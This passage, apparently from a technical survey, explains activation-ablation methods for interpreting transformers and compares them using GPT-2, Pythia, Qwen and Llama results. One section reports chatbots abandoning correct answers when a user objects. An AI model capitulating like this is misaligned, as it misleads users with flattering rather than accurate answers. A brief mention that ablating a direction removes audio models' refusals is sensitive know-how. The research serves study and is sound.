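L12H3 (layer 12, head 3) looked like the source of the feature under zero ablation, but when the experimenter tried mean ablation, ablating L12H3 or any other head did not reduce the feature at all. The two methods sometimes agree, since ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% with both.

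The experimenter's explanation was that a head output of exactly zero had never occurred in training, so the model's response to it was unpredictable. The mean result also has a weakness, because the average came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 writes much the same "this token is a repeat" signal on each sequence, the mean retains that signal and the feature survives, even though head 3 drives it. A mean over ordinary text, where most tokens are not such repeats, could separate the two explanations. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that L12H3 supplies information that varies between these prompts, but it leaves open whether the head's constant output switches the feature on.

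*Thinking Sparks!* used zeros because the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests. It therefore treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

Zero ablation is not always more destructive than mean ablation. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do a task with everything else ablated. In nearly every comparison, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so the project switched to zeros. In hindsight, its author suspected that this was a mistake and that mean ablation might have given larger circuits that were more faithful to the model.

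### Values from other prompts

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it produces on a different prompt. The positions in the two prompts must line up, so Li and Janson keep only the first tokens of the other prompt if it is too long and pad it on the left if it is too short.

The more the two prompts differ, the more damage the swap does, even if the differences are unrelated to the task. Li and Janson compared the Mary-and-John prompts with prompts like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 12. The year prompts all share one template, so two random prompts differ only in the noun and the years, and resampling did relatively little harm. The Mary-and-John prompts use several sentence structures, so a swap may put the vector for "store" where the vector for a name should be, and the loss was relatively high.

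Counterfactual ablation avoids this by choosing the other prompt deliberately. For the Mary-and-John task, π replaces the names with different random names and keeps every other token. For the year task, it changes the first year to one ending in 01, so almost any two-digit completion is valid. Later layers then receive values that fit the rest of the sentence, and the change in output mainly reflects the names or the year.

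The method needs prompts that match token for token, which aren't available for many questions. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one place, so the vector for "city" is replaced by the vector for "a". Swapping the order of two sentences, or misspelling a word so that it splits into different tokens, also misaligns the prompts. Counterfactual mean ablation uses the average over all the counterfactual prompts, so the replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt, but it also no longer fits any particular sentence.

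Adding Gaussian noise doesn't require a second prompt. The noise z usually has mean zero and covariance 9Σ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of the activations' normal variances. Li and Janson added this noise to the "Eiffel Tower" embeddings. It leaves some information in place, which can make later measurements less clear, including those in causal tracing. Causal tracing corrupts the subject of a factual prompt, restores the normal output of a few layers, and measures what share of the lost probability comes back.

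Li and Janson ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with both this noise and the trained constant. For windows of five attention layers at the final token, the largest recovery was 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with the constant. In the middle layers, around 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and only 1.7% with the constant. Recovery was therefore concentrated in a few layers with the constant, rather than spread thinly across most layers as it was with noise.

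### The dispute over mean and resample ablation

Mean and resample ablation are both total, meaning that the replacement value carries no information about the current input, and they take about the same amount of compute once the activations are available. Researchers still disagree about which one better tests the claim that a component doesn't matter.

The case for resampling comes from *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method that tests an explanation of a model by swapping in activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. It gives three arguments against using zeros or means. The first is that the mean may be a value the component never produces. Suppose a neuron is +1 or −1 equally often, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 1, so the neuron gives those layers no information. Resampling inserts +1 or −1 and correctly finds no effect. Mean ablation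 inserts 0, whose square is 0, a value the later layers never normally receive, so it would make a useless neuron look important.

The second argument is that such values can push a performance score either way. A model that predicts a number might answer too high whenever the output of one of its modules is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then improve the score on data where the model normally guesses too low and worsen it where the model normally guesses too high, though the module may be irrelevant in both cases.

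The third concerns variation. Consider a model trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to a backup, M3, if M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 activates the backup, so M2 appears unimportant. Resampling M2 leaves the backup off, so the model uses a wrong value and performance falls. *Causal scrubbing* takes this as a reason to prefer resampling, since M2 does matter in normal operation.

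Defenders of mean ablation reply that resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, which is why Dahiya and Blondin averaged over many names instead. The example of M2 and M3 can also be read this way, since resampling measures the harm from a wrong value in M2, while zeroing measures how well the model performs without one. Resampling is therefore more useful for understanding how the model normally works, and zeroing for deciding whether to prune M2.

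Resampling can double the measured effect compared with mean replacement, even though both methods delete the same information. Suppose the output depends linearly on A, and we measure squared error. Replacing A(x) with its mean gives an expected error proportional to Var(A). Replacing it with A(x′) gives twice that error, because the inserted value varies as well as the removed one.

Another option is to resample the value from many prompts and average the outputs. If f(x, a) is the output with value a inserted, this gives E[f(x, a)], whereas mean ablation computes f(x, E[a]). The two are equal if f is linear in a, but transformers are not linear, so they generally differ. Averaging the outputs avoids inserting values the model would never produce and reduces the effect of any single misleading sample, but it requires many more runs.

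Tests that use resampling can also fail to reject a false explanation, and *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports cases where this happened because effects cancelled. If a swap raises the loss on some prompts and lowers it on others, the average may not change. Checking the loss on each prompt as well as the average guards against some of this.

The argument about impossible values is strong for components whose outputs fall into separate clusters, and weaker where outputs spread evenly around a centre. But Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can nearly be computed from the other neurons in its layer. Any replacement, even a resampled one, therefore creates a combination of values that the model would almost never produce on its own.

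### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose another constant, the value a neuron takes most often. They sort its activations over a dataset into bins of width ε, find the fullest bin, and insert the midpoint:

```
k_max = the bin with the most activations
a_peak = (lower edge of bin k_max) + ε/2
```

Replacing a neuron's activation with its peak, the value it takes most often, is based on the idea that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from this default when it detects something. If so, the default is the natural value to represent "nothing detected", and the mean is slightly off because it includes activations from inputs where the neuron did detect something. In the models examined, most neurons inside attention heads had a single peak at about zero, where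 zero, mean and peak nearly coincide. A minority had peaks elsewhere, and some had two.

To compare the methods, they ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10%. With half of them ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peaks, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Three kinds of resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%. OPT 1.3B, a smaller language model, gave the same ranking. In an image transformer, the differences between peak, mean and zero were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, the peak was slightly better at first, but much worse than both zero and the mean with 90% of the neurons ablated.

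Resampling performed poorly partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from runs on random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, rather than from other passages in the test data. Values resampled from real text would probably have done less damage.

### Optimal ablation

Zeros, means and peaks are all guesses at a harmless constant. Li and Janson's optimal ablation looks for the constant that in fact does the least harm. As before, M(x) is the normal output, and M_A(x, a) is the output with component A set to a. For each candidate a, define the expected loss

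```
g(a) = E_X [ KL( M(X) ‖ M_A(X, a) ) ]
a*   = argmin_a g(a)
Δ_opt = g(a*)
```

where X is a random prompt from D. The loss compares the ablated model with the normal model, not with the correct answer, so the normal model itself scores zero. Δ_opt is called the optimal ablation gap. Other methods have gaps too, which come from the same formula with a different value inserted.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than Δ_opt. To prove this, let a be the replacement value, possibly random, used by an arbitrary total ablation.

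1. Its gap is the expected loss over both X and a. We can first fix a, average over X, and then average over a.
2. By the definition of total ablation, a is independent of X. Fixing a therefore leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, and the inner average is g(a). The gap is E_a[g(a)].
3. For every a, g(a) ≥ g(a*), so the average of g(a) is at least g(a*) as well. Hence the gap is at least Δ_opt.

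The replacement value a is constant in zero and mean ablation but varies in resampling. Resampling and the optimal constant delete the same information, so if resampling has a gap of 0.05 and the optimal constant has a gap of 0.01, the extra 0.04 is due to spoofing. Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation and Gaussian noise because their replacement values depend on the prompt, and these methods can have gaps below Δ_opt.

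There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent:

```
a ← mean of A(x) over D
repeat:
    draw a batch of prompts from D
    loss ← average KL between normal and ablated outputs
    a ← a − η · (gradient of loss with respect to a)
```

Optimization changes only the entries of a, while the model's weights stay fixed. The mean is a sensible starting point because it is optimal when the output is linear in A, the coefficients are independent of A's value, and the loss is squared error. The less linear the later layers are, the further a* may lie from the mean.

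For an attention head, Li and Janson fitted the constant before the head's output matrix is applied. In GPT-2 small this means fitting 64 numbers instead of 768, and the result is always a vector the head could write. They fitted a separate constant for each position when studying single components, and one constant for all positions when studying circuits. The single constant can be used on ordinary text, where a given position doesn't play the same role in every prompt.

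Unlike using zero or the mean, fitting the replacement value by gradient descent risks finding one that activates a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would gain little from keeping unused mechanisms that could perform them. The optimal constant is also not always neutral. If a component always sends a strong, exact signal, every possible value may indicate some specific input, and even the best one will give later layers false information to some degree.

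### The methods compared on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson measured the gaps for all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference because its matched prompts make it the best of the earlier methods at isolating lost information.

| Method | Mean gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
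|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the zero-ablation gap, 82% of the resampling gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap came from misleading values. The medians for mean and resample ablation differ by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of two from the linear calculation, although the average gaps differ by a factor of only 1.4.

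The rank correlations matter more to someone who only wants to know which components are important. Mean, resample and counterfactual mean ablation rank the components about equally well by this measure, and zero ablation is clearly worse. The disputed choice between mean and resample ablation would have made little difference to the ranking here.

Counterfactual and optimal ablation produce similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation. A few components must account for most of that difference. For those components, substituting the value from a prompt with different names widens the gap far more than substituting the best constant, presumably because the new names steer the later layers toward a wrong answer.

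A larger comparison in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gave a different result about which replacement value leads to the best circuits in practice. With a fast gradient-based search on GPT-2, circuits found with counterfactual values had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants, where 0 is a perfect match to the full model. But *MIB* acknowledges that it scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way.

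One of its tests avoids this bias by using a model built to contain a known circuit, so a method's choices can be checked directly. On that test, where a perfect score is 1, the same search scored slightly higher with means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77) than with counterfactual values (0.73). *MIB* also simplified optimal ablation by fitting the constants before the search, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit. Computing the constants becomes impractical as models grow, and the benchmark reports no optimal ablation results for its Gemma and Llama models.

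*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a similar dependence on the replacement value. Several gradient-based methods that identified important components well under counterfactual replacement did much worse under zero ablation.

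## Removing a direction or subspace instead of a whole component

Replacing a head's output or a whole residual stream vector removes all the information in it. A researcher who suspects that the model uses one property, such as whether the subject is plural, would rather remove only that property. Directional ablation does this by assuming that states with the property lie further along some direction than states without it.

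### The projection formula

Let u be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction to remove. Any state h splits into a part along u and a part at right angles to u:

```
h = (h·u) u + h⊥          with h⊥·u = 0
```

The number h·u is the projection of h onto u. To ablate the direction, we replace this number with a constant m and keep h⊥:

```
h' = h⊥ + m u = h − (h·u − m) u
```

After the ablation, h'·u = m for every prompt, so the projection onto u no longer carries any information. Setting m = 0 corresponds to zero ablation, and setting m to the average projection over a dataset corresponds to mean ablation. In the general ablation formula, the matrix P that selects the part to change is now uuᵀ.

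Take h = (2, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0):

```
h·u     = 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 + 2·0 = 2
m = 0:    h' = (2, 1, 2) − 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0)   = (0.8, −0.6, 2)
m = 1.5:  h' = (2, 1, 2) − 0.5·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.7, 0.6, 2)
```

Removing the direction u changed the first two entries but set neither to zero, because u is a mixture of the first two axes. Zeroing a single entry is the special case where u lies along an axis.

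The formula fails if u does not have length 1. The vector (3, 4, 0) points the same way as u, but using it in place of u without rescaling gives a dot product with h of 10 and h' = (−28, −39, 2).

Directional ablation with m = 0 also shortens the vector, here from 3 to about 2.24. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, restore the original length:

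```
h' = (‖h‖ / ‖h⊥‖) · h⊥
```

In the example, this gives (1.07, −0.80, 2.68). Like any rescaling of the stream, it mainly changes the size of later writes relative to what the stream already contains.

Foo and Lee also test whether the damage comes from removing the coordinate h·u. They record h·u at the last position of the prompt, ablate the direction u, and then add the recorded multiple of u back at every position. In one audio-language model, this recovered 95% of the lost tendency to refuse harmful requests, while adding back a random coordinate recovered none. The rescaling can therefore account for little of the loss.

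### Several directions at once

A property with many possible values may occupy more than one direction. If the columns of a matrix U are k unit vectors at right angles to each other, we can remove all of them with

```
h' = h − U Uᵀ h
```

Here Uᵀh lists the k projections, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector to subtract.

The directions must be at right angles. Suppose we remove v = (1, 0, 0) from the same h and then remove u:

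```
remove v:  (2, 1, 2) → (0, 1, 2)
remove u:  (0, 1, 2) − 0.8·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.48, 0.36, 2)
```

The first step set the component along v to zero, and the second step changed it to −0.48. The two directions overlap, so subtracting a multiple of u also changes the component along v. That component is now −0.48 times the second entry of h, so it still varies with the prompt. Repeating both steps shrinks it to 36% of its previous size each time, but it never reaches zero.

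The remedy is to subtract from u its part along v, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescale the result to (0, 1, 0). Removing v and this new vector, in either order, gives (0, 0, 2). A QR decomposition, which most numerical libraries provide, does the same for any number of independent directions.

### Finding the direction

The simplest method takes two sets of prompts, one with the property and one without, and subtracts their average states:

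```
δ = mean of h with the property − mean of h without it
u = δ / ‖δ‖
```

EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* gives a reason to prefer removing δ, the difference between the two groups' mean states. If a label Z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the covariance between the state and the label is p(1−p)δ. Removing the δ direction therefore removes all the covariance and gives both groups the same average state.

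Another option is to train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction to remove. The weights give one way to predict the property, but they need not point in the direction along which the states vary with the property. In Jiang's example, a model stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate has weights (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y perfectly. The difference of means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0).

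Probe weights can also mislead because of how the states are scaled. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training the probe. To use the probe on the original states, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation, which increases the relative weight of coordinates that barely vary. Jiang fine-tuned a Mamba model to track whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far, and found that the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Ablating it reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but an ablation that hardly changes the state can't show whether the model uses the property.

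### Erasing everything a linear probe could read

A linear classifier can do better than a constant guess only if the groups have different average states. *LEACE* (2023) uses this fact to remove a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the states as little as possible. For a property with two values, the formula is

```
h' = h − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] δ
```

where μ is the mean of h and Σ is its covariance matrix. Like directional ablation, this subtracts a multiple of δ. Ablating the difference of means also equalises the two averages, so it blocks linear classifiers too. LEACE differs in how much it subtracts, because it takes into account how the coordinates vary together.

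Suppose the states have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and δ = (1, 0). Directional ablation sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it to half the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so a linear classifier can't use this prediction to tell them apart. The average squared change is 0.75 under LEACE and 1 under directional ablation.

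If every example's label is known, an even smaller edit is possible. When the two groups are equally common, EleutherAI shifts each by half of δ towards the other. Because this edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the label that a nonlinear classifier can find. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

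Ordinary LEACE doesn't add such traces, but it leaves any nonlinear ones that were already there. If one group takes the values −1 and 1 and the other takes −3 and 3, both average zero, but squaring the values separates them. Later layers are nonlinear, so they could use that difference. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to make the groups' whole distributions match, and finds that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure means removing more of the state.

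An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe beats chance. Jiang used it to re-examine properties that models had seemed not to use. In small models trained to track odd and even counts or to compose permutations, ablating a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. The iterative method removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten task-architecture combinations. Removing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

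Those erasures were large, however. The transformer trained on odd and even counts lost 96 of its 128 dimensions on average, although LEACE needs to remove only one direction to block every linear classifier for a two-valued property. The comparison with random subspaces shows that the number of dimensions removed doesn't explain the damage by itself, but the 96 directions may also have contained other information the model needed. In Pythia-160M, removing 256 of 768 dimensions reduced accuracy above chance on the same task by 71%, compared with 2.4% for random ones. After most of the erasures in pretrained models, probes still performed above chance.

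### Sparse-autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder are candidate directions that require no labels. If feature j has strength z_j and a fixed direction d_j, and b is a constant, the exact state is

```
h = b + Σ z_j d_j + e
```

where e is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the autoencoder misses. If a researcher sets z_j to zero and puts the reconstruction into the stream, the model loses both the feature and e. Comparing this run with a normal one then mixes the two effects.

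*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* avoids the problem by computing the reconstruction with and without the feature and adding only the difference to the original state. The error cancels, and the edit becomes h' = h − z_j d_j. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, instead use the reconstruction in the baseline run as well. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that lacks e.

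Both edits differ from projecting out d_j. The autoencoder computes z_j with its encoder, and z_j is zero whenever the feature is inactive. Feature ablation then leaves h unchanged, but directional ablation would still remove whatever other features contribute along d_j.

In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, one chain of features seemed to represent being inside parentheses. Ablating it on a prompt about Lisp reduced the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42.2% to almost nothing, while ablating one arbitrary feature in each of the same layers reduced it by 3 percentage points. The evidence was weaker for a chain of features for words beginning with C. After "a new report from C", ablating the chosen features eliminated the 14.9% probability of the token "NET", but ablating arbitrary features reduced it by 14.8 points. Ablating everything except the chosen features ruined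 the output.

Hardy and Padó searched six GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen models for features that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena, and picked the features that were more active on the ungrammatical versions. Ablating a real error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more likely without changing the likelihood of grammatical ones. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the chosen features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, while ablating random features lowered both by about 0.02. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all their criteria with statistical significance. Most of the features therefore affected how likely sentences were in general, whether or not they were grammatical.

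### One layer or every layer

Removing a direction at one layer doesn't stop later layers from writing along it. If the state is (y, y) and we remove the first coordinate before block 5, block 5 can read y from the second coordinate and write it back into the first.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, observed something like this in Pythia-70M. They trained a probe to distinguish texts the model has memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from close paraphrases, and tested it on texts it had not seen. At depth four, its accuracy was 0.643 higher than that of a probe separating two sets of paraphrases. Projecting out the probe's direction at that depth reduced the gap to 0.161, but later layers partly rebuilt it by depth six, the end of the model. Recall of the texts fell by at most 0.116 nats per token. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction is separate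 from the mechanism that recites the text. Another possible explanation for the small drop in recall is that the later layers restored some of what recitation needs.

To keep the direction out of the stream, a researcher has to remove it after every write. In a sequential block, that means projecting it out at the block's input, between the attention and MLP layers, and at the block's output. In a parallel block, projecting it out at the input and output is enough, because nothing reads the stream between the attention and MLP writes.

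We can get the same result by editing the weights of everything that writes to the stream. If W_out and b_out are the matrix and bias that produce a layer's output, we replace them with

```
W_out' = (I − u uᵀ) W_out
b_out' = (I − u uᵀ) b_out
```

and project u out of every embedding vector too. Each write is now at right angles to u, and so is their sum at any depth. The edited model computes exactly what the original computes with hooks that set the projection to zero after every write. For a constant m other than zero, we add m·u to each token's embedding. The equivalence requires the same u and m at every layer and position, so a researcher who wants to leave some positions alone still needs hooks.

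A direction that represents a property at layer 19 may represent something else at layer 3. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduces for language models, therefore fits a new eraser at each layer. It fits each one on hidden states computed with the earlier layers' erasers already applied.

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a single layer to ablate. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to report how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, the last layer, but ablating its direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30.2 points on average. Ablating a random direction at layer 7 lowered it by 0.4 points.

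### Two behaviours ablated across layers

Chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behavior in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models 568 trivia questions, objected to each answer, and had another language model grade the replies. For each question on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they took the difference between its average hidden states in the two cases, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing replies to the same question keeps differences in question difficulty out of the direction.

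Before ablating a direction, they tested how well it separated the two outcomes on questions left out of the fit. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of resisting. The threshold was 0.70, and only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

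| Model | AUROC | Correct answers reversed, normal run | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a direction matters causally when it exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap widely. A run on Qwen2.5-14B would have added a useful fourth case, but they postponed it because of a spending limit. Even in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about three quarters of the reversals remained.

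The design also has a confound, because the direction may partly encode the wording of the objections. Each question received one objection of each type, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment, so the two outcomes for a question always followed different types of objection. Aamir and Bin Adil checked for this by fitting a separate direction within each type. These directions all had positive cosine similarity with one another, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

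Ablation had a much larger effect in *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), a study of how a model's own answers influence its next ones. Armstrong asks 22 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess a game?". He fixes the first answer as Yes or No and measures how much this shifts the log-odds of Yes on the second question. The Yes and No versions of the conversation differ in one token, and the difference between the hidden states at that token gives a direction for each question. Averaging these directions over questions gives one shared direction per layer.

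Armstrong replaced the projection onto this shared direction with its mean over ordinary text, at every position in a band of layers. At most 17% of the effect remained in any model, while ablating a random direction left between 75% and 106%. Ablating the shared direction at a single layer and only at the first answer's token left between 16% and 88%. By that layer, part of the information about the answer had already reached later positions.

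The full ablation made some models much worse at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 15.4. When the ablation left the first token unchanged, perplexity rose by only 10% in that model and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-tuned models, and the ablation still removed most of the effect. How closely the shared direction matched the main axis along which states vary in ordinary text helped predict the increase in perplexity. The size of the change at the first token did not, even though the state there often contains a few enormous values.

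Removing the direction while leaving the first token intact still changed more than a third of Qwen3-1.7B's and Qwen3-4B's answers to questions asked on their own. The direction is therefore not specific to consistency between answers in these two models, where it seems to carry part of a general tendency to answer yes or no.

### Decodable but apparently unused

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* trains two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Linear probes on the last layer's states partly recovered the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure (0.35).

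Removing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy. For distance, the experimenters removed between 2 and 32 of the 64 dimensions, choosing either those that the probe used or random ones:

| Dimensions removed | Change in accuracy, probe's subspace | Change in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
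| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing the probe's subspace, at up to 8 dimensions, hardly hurt the model's performance, while removing random subspaces of the same size hurt it considerably. The experimenters also blocked the second layer's attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, this lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. They conclude that the model uses attention to find the matching bracket and doesn't rely on the depth and distance that probes can read.

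One of their own tests complicates this, because removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second layer's attention head reduced the attention on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. The model therefore seems to use this information when computing attention. The probes were fitted to the last layer's states, which are computed after that attention step, so an ablation there can only test whether the final readout needs depth and distance. By Jiang's argument, the same information could also survive in other directions.

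*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. A probe predicted nesting depth in a one-layer transformer, and Singh removed the main direction of the probe's weight matrix (its top right-singular vector) from the transformer's final states. The share of strings that the model predicted without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

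The tasks explain much of the difference. Singh's strings interleave several types of bracket that don't have to nest, and the model must list every bracket that could come next. A closing bracket of a given type is allowed whenever the depth for that type is above zero, so the readout depends directly on depth. In the nested strings, the right closing bracket depends on which type was opened last, which can't be inferred from depth.

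## How later layers use the altered state

Suppose a hook changes the residual stream at one position from h[l] to h[l] + d. If the hook zeroes the vector, d is −h[l]. If it removes one head's output, d is minus that output. The skip connection only copies and adds, so d arrives at the end of the last block at full size. On the way there, every later component reads the altered stream and may write something different from what it writes in a normal run. If Δw_k is the change in component k's write, the final stream changes by

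```
Δh[L] = d + Σ Δw_k        (over all components after the change)
```

The choice of ablation determines d. The sum depends on how the attention layers, MLP layers and LayerNorm respond, and it can add to the damage or cancel most of it.

### Attention and MLP layers

An attention head at position t computes

```
score[t,s]  = q[t] · k[s] / √d_head            for every s ≤ t
weight[t,s] = softmax of the scores over s
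output[t]   = Σ weight[t,s] · W_O v[s]
```

An attention head multiplies the normalised stream at a position by three learned matrices to get the query q, the key k and the value v. W_O is the head's output matrix, and d_head is the length of its queries.

Suppose the hook changes only the vector at "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the next attention layer, a head has a new query at "Mary", so it may attend to different earlier tokens. At the final "to", the head compares its unchanged query with a new key from "Mary" and copies a new value if it attends there. Nothing changes at "When" in this block or any later one, because no position reads from a later position.

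A new key also changes how much the head copies from other positions, because the attention weights sum to 1. If the scores for "Mary" and "John" are 2 and 0 and we ignore the other tokens, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the change lowers the score for "Mary" to 0, both weights become 0.5. The head now copies about four times as much from "John", although the vector at "John" hasn't changed. By the next block, the stream at "to" has changed, so the queries computed from it change too.

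An MLP layer can't spread a change to other positions, but its response isn't proportional to d. For example, a neuron might leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, which roughly approximates the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia. If its normal input is 2, lowering the input by 1 lowers the output by 1, but lowering it by 5 lowers the output by only 2. If its normal input is −1, raising it by 3 activates the neuron, which then writes a vector that was absent from the normal run.

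Removing an attention output changes the input to the same block's MLP if the block is sequential, but only the input to later blocks if it is parallel. The difference matters most at the end of the model. In GPT-2 small, which uses sequential blocks, removing a head in the last block still affects that block's MLP. In Pythia-160M, which uses parallel blocks, no attention or MLP layer comes after a head in the last block, so the altered stream goes straight to the final LayerNorm.

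### LayerNorm rescales what remains

LayerNorm can change how strongly a component reads parts of the stream that the ablation left alone. Suppose the stream is the sum of a = (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = (3, −3, 3, −3), and leave out the learned scale and offset:

```
a + b = (4, −4, 3, −3)    mean 0, standard deviation √12.5 ≈ 3.54
a     = (1, −1, 0, 0)     mean 0, standard deviation √0.5  ≈ 0.71

a as read with b present:  a / 3.54 ≈ (0.28, −0.28, 0, 0)
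a as read without b:       a / 0.71 ≈ (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0)
```

Removing b makes every later component at that position read a five times as strongly, including components that did not use b. If the removed vector instead pointed against the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream longer, and later components read everything else more weakly.

A single head usually contributes much less of the stream than b does here, so removing it changes the standard deviation by a few per cent. But this small change rescales the whole stream, which can contribute many logits.

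### Total, direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies three definitions from causal inference to language models. Suppose an ablation changes component A's output from a to ã, and Y is the logit or other measure of interest.

- The total effect is the change in Y when A outputs ã and everything after it responds.
- The direct effect is the change in Y when A outputs ã but all other components keep the outputs from the normal run.
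- The indirect effect is the change in Y when A keeps its normal output but the later components write what they would have written after the ablation.

The one-number model from earlier makes the difference concrete. The stream starts at 3, block 0 adds twice its input, and block 1 subtracts a third of its input:

| Run | Block 0 adds | Block 1 adds | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | −3 | 6 | |
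| Block 0 zeroed, block 1 responds | 0 | −1 | 2 | total: −4 |
| Block 0 zeroed, block 1 frozen | 0 | −3 | 0 | direct: −6 |
| Block 0 normal, block 1 as after the ablation | 6 | −1 | 8 | indirect: +2 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the output is a plain sum, but they generally don't when there is a LayerNorm before the logits.

Only components that write at the final position can directly affect the next-token prediction. A head that writes at "Mary" can influence the prediction only if another head later moves the information to the final token, "to".

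Researchers often estimate direct effects without a second run. They keep the final LayerNorm's standard deviation σ at its normal value, which makes the logits linear in each component's write. For token v, with W_U[v] as its row of the unembedding matrix and with ã − a centred to have mean zero,

```
direct effect on logit v ≈ W_U[v] · (γ ⊙ (ã − a)) / σ
```

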